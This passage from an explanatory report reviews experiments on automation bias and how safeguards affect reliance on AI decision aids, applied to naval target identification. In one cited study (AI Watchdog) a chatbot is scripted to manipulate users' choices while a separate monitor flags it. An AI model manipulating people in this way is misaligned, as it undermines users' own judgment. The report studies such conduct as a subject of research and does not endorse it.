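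Deciding first took the doctors about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. A doctor who spends over ten minutes on a case can spare that. A captain with three minutes would lose about half of that time to a delay that long, although judging one radar track should take less time than diagnosing a patient.

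In the trial, the model was also more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them. The doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where it had not seen a doctor's answers. An officer who records a first judgment should therefore keep it from the model until the model has answered.

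Recording first judgments would also let a navy calculate how much weight its officers give an aid. The navy could compare those judgments over several months to look for drift. Recording them might not prevent drift, because Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the AI's answer and still adopted its bias.

### Delaying or withholding the answer

An aid can show the evidence before its own conclusion. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read background information and saw a high or low number, in either order, before estimating a quantity. Their estimates stayed closer to the number when they saw it first. On average, those estimates were 51% as far from the number as the truth was, compared with 68% when the information came first. The number was not a machine's advice, but an aid that displays "5 minutes" before an officer has looked at the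 track could have a similar effect.

A designer can also withhold the answer and let the aid help with parts of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people an AI's two most likely answers. On questions the AI got right, people scored 43.5% without help, 60.9% with the two answers and 35.8% with help on parts of the problem. On questions it got wrong, the two answers made no significant difference. Withholding the answer appeared to avoid over-reliance, but it also removed the benefit of the AI.

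As a compromise, a display can report a condition instead of giving a command. The icing experiment suggests this is safer when the aid makes mistakes and the person has a few seconds to work out a response.

### Confidence, sources and reasons

Trials offer little support for displaying an aid's confidence as a number to show people when to doubt it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when the aid displayed the strength of its evidence. Some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants saw a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, which made no significant difference. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with wording that matched the model's real uncertainty, although their readers still had no better answer of their own. A confidence display adds almost no delay, so it may be worth having if crews have a fallback, such as a second sensor.

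Showing people where an AI's advice came from can backfire. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photograph and the specifications.

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two readings agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate accuracy, but participants treated it as confirmation. When they could see that the readings agreed, they accepted correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Seeing that the readings disagreed had almost no effect on their decisions.

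A combat display that listed "radar: hostile" and "emissions: hostile" might mislead a captain if one program had produced both lines, because they could share the same mistakes. Showing which sensors had contributed and whether each was working would be more useful.

Explanations gave a similar result in the same experiment. They raised accuracy by about three percentage points, mainly because participants followed correct advice more often. They did not help participants catch wrong advice, which was rejected 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one.

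*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how AI explanations affected tutors and members of the public as they assessed tutoring. Written reasoning made over-reliance worse, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. When a wrong AI label appeared by itself, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 76%. When written reasoning was the only explanation, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the public.

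*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and full explanations worked better still. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar.

The tasks probably account for the difference. Anyone can check a proposed path by adding up the distances, but a paragraph about why a car is overpriced gives the reader little to verify. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research that concluded that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An aid that reports "descending through 7,000 feet" gives the captain something to compare with the radar, while one that reports "flight profile consistent with attack" does not.

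### Counter-arguments and warnings

An aid could also present arguments against its own recommendation. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research on devil's advocates, people a group appoints to challenge its view. They often argue weakly because they don't believe what they are saying. A language model doesn't have this problem. In an earlier experiment, a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions. Those participants could talk to one another, so the result may not apply to a person alone.

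A program that objects to every label will object whether the contact is hostile or harmless, so the objection alone should not change the captain's estimate of the threat. The program helps by naming something the captain can check, such as an airliner due to depart at that time.

Warnings work better when they appear only at suspicious moments. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics to steer their choices. People with no protection followed the chatbot 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw a short warning when a separate program detected manipulation. People who had to write a reply to each warning did not differ detectably from those with no protection. Briefing people before the conversation did not clearly reduce how often they followed the chatbot.

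With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest benefits. It still suggests why the word "Verify" did nothing for Skitka's students, because that word was constant, while these warnings depended on what the chatbot had just written. The monitoring program was not very reliable, matching the researchers' script only about 80% of the time during the experiment.

Prompts to pay attention have been tested on drivers in the real world. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and gave drivers more prominent alerts to pay attention. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later into both the driver-assistance feature and the update.

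### Training people to doubt the aid

Training takes no time during an emergency, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, found that trained people can still be misled by AI errors. All 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

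The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, and the others 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations did no harm, the gap on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. Nobody had to use the AI, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did.

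Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial does not show how much worse they would have done without it. In Skitka's study, explaining the bias to students did cut their commission errors by about a third. West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though their training may not be the reason.

Professional experience partly protects judgment from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

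Exercises with planted AI errors might teach commanders to question the AI in a way that lectures cannot. The nearest evidence comes from Tao's nuclear crisis experiment, in which people who had seen the AI raise one absurd alarm later launched no more often than people with no AI. But they might have ignored a true warning just as readily.

Planted errors can also teach crews the wrong error rate. If an aid mislabels one contact in 100 but an exercise has it mislabel one in ten, crews may come to expect ten times as many mistakes as they will meet at sea. Instructors could correct this by telling crews the true rate afterwards and by planting only the kinds of error the aid makes. Crews would then learn when to doubt the aid, which is more useful than doubting it in general.

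Regular practice without the aid addresses loss of skill. The evidence for it comes mainly from pilots, whose recent practice predicted their precision better than their total experience did. No trial has tested how often a naval officer would need such practice. Unaided drills take up training time, but they would also let a captain see what the crew can do if the aid fails.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to make pilots feel more accountable. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people paid for accuracy consulted the AI less and gave more correct answers, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI.

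A captain already has stronger reasons to be right than a ten-cent bonus. A navy can, however, change which decisions it asks officers to explain. If it demands reasons only from those who reject the aid's advice, following the advice becomes the safer choice for an officer's career. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that incentive but add paperwork.

### Second judges and rules set in advance

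When a second person is available, the experiments on crews suggest giving that person different information and asking for their judgment before they know the label or the captain's opinion. Suppose an aid's "hostile" label has brought a captain to even odds that a contact is hostile. A second officer who works only from radio calls and electronic emissions, and is right 90% of the time, would move the odds to 9 to 1 by judging the contact hostile, or to 1 to 9 by judging it not hostile. The officer who usually repeats the label could raise the odds only to about 1.2 to 1 by agreeing.

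A duty to voice dissent helps only if somebody has to respond. On the Vincennes, an officer called out "possible COMAIR" and the captain raised a hand. A stricter rule might require the captain to answer the objection before firing, or at least to read the one figure it concerns, which would take a few seconds. The shootdowns suggest this rule is worth trying, but they don't show that it would work.

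A remote reviewer can help when a ship still has communications and more than a few minutes to decide, as it might before boarding a cargo ship. The reviewer needs the sensor data as well as the ship's conclusion. Headquarters approved the Vincennes's engagement based on what the ship reported, so its approval added almost no independent judgment.

Only rules set in advance still work when a commander has no communications link, no colleague and almost no time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders specify the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision aid. It also recommends that operators pass examinations before using one in lethal operations, that units renew their certification regularly, and that a designated officer in each unit record the aid's failures and its users' mistakes. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability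 In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for written procedures that require a human to verify lethal actions, and for independent boards to investigate every failure.

These proposals are untested, and their value depends on what counts as verification. A useful rule names the check, for example: "If the IFF system is faulty, do not fire on a silent aircraft until you have read its height twice." It should also say when to follow the aid at once, as pilots must now do with TCAS. However, the people who write the rules may not foresee every situation. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Nobody is likely to have written a rule for those settings.

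### What governments have asked for

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed. It calls on states to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that this training alone will not be enough.

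The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover aids that recommend targets, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend it to them. They want it to make one named person accountable for each engagement that uses such an aid, and to require people to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process.

Careful review would require a large staff at the pace of the Iran war. If 1,000 targets a day each needed three ten-minute reviews, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. An armed force without enough reviewers would have to strike fewer targets or accept quicker reviews.

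The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite in their proposal, already provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Such a framework could establish how often a model is wrong, but testing the model alone would not show how officers respond to its errors. Oversight has also been understaffed: the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

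### When checking costs lives

Every safeguard that slows people down or makes them more sceptical does so even when the aid is right. A captain who stops to write down a first impression while a missile is approaching may lose the ship.

The trials support this objection. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding the AI did harm more than twice as often as it did good. Participants were more likely to override wrong advice (39%) than right advice (28%). But the AI was right 75% of the time, so always following it would have been more accurate than any of the four groups, none of which exceeded 67%.

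In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67%. The researchers did not report or test that difference, and it could be due to chance.

If the five-point loss is real, forcing helps overall only when the AI is wrong at least 21% of the time (5 ÷ (5 + 19)), assuming all errors are equally harmful. Over 1,000 decisions with an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would prevent about ten mistakes where the aid was wrong (50 × 0.19) and cause about 48 where it was right (950 × 0.05). Forcing would then be justified only if following wrong advice did at least about five times as much harm as not following right advice.

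That ratio is plausible for only some decisions at sea. Mistakenly firing on an airliner can kill hundreds of people, but so can ignoring an inbound missile. Friction makes most sense when the action is irreversible, the aid is known to be weak on that kind of contact, and enough time remains. It makes least sense against a ballistic missile seconds away. In that case, the navy has to beforehand test the system and decide when crews may follow it immediately.

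### Three minutes alone

Suppose an officer is alone at a display when an unidentified aircraft appears, and has three minutes before it is too late to fire. The aid can sound an alert without showing how it has labeled the aircraft. The following procedure combines the more promising safeguards, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Time | Step | Has anyone tested this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the watch | Find out which sensors and links are faulty. Set the odds required for firing and a default in case a check fails. | No trial. The Gettysburg shows the danger of not knowing about faults. |
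| 0:00–0:20 | With the label hidden, read the height, speed and course. Record a judgment, including "unknown", and a probability. | Yes, in civilian tasks, with mixed results. |
| 0:20–0:30 | Reveal the label and the evidence behind it. | Partly. Separate readings made people agree more, not check better. |
| 0:30–0:45 | Name the likeliest harmless explanation, and one observation that would tell it apart from an attack. | Only in part. Written replies to warnings brought no detectable benefit. |
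| 0:45–1:45 | Make that observation, using information the aid did not use. | Not as part of such a procedure. |
| 1:45–2:00 | Compare the resulting odds with the limit set before the watch, and decide. | No. |
| 2:00–3:00 | Act or keep watching. Read the height again immediately before firing. | No. |

Suppose the officer will fire only if the odds that the aircraft is hostile are above 4 to 1. The officer first estimates a 10% chance that it is hostile, or odds of 1 to 9, based on its course and the usual traffic. The aid then labels the aircraft "hostile" based on its radar signature. Given the hit and false-alarm rates in the earlier example, the label raises the odds to 1 to 1, which is not enough to fire.

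The most likely harmless explanation is an airliner that has just taken off, which would be climbing. An attacker would probably be descending. The officer watches the aircraft's altitude for ten seconds and uses the rest of the minute to call it by radio. Assume that at this range a descent is five times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, and a climb is five times as likely from an airliner. If the aircraft is descending and does not answer, the odds of an attack are at least 5 to 1, and the officer fires. If it is climbing, the odds fall to 1 to 5 before any reply, and the officer holds fire and keeps calling.

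If the aid has already used the height to choose its label, the odds should stay even, because adjusting them for height would count the same descent twice. The radio call then becomes the important check, and its value depends on whether an airliner would be listening to that frequency. The officer therefore needs to see which evidence the aid used, even though a list of sources did not help people catch errors in the used-car experiment.

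With 20 seconds instead of three minutes, the officer could rely only on preparation done before the watch and perhaps one glance at the height. With an hour, the officer could send the sensor data to a remote reviewer and wait for an answer.

A navy could test the procedure in a simulator by randomly assigning lone officers to use it or to work as they do now. The trial would need both right and wrong labels, at roughly the rates crews meet at sea, because using only wrong labels would favour any procedure that made officers slower to fire. It would also have to count the attackers that got through as well as the friendly aircraft shot down.
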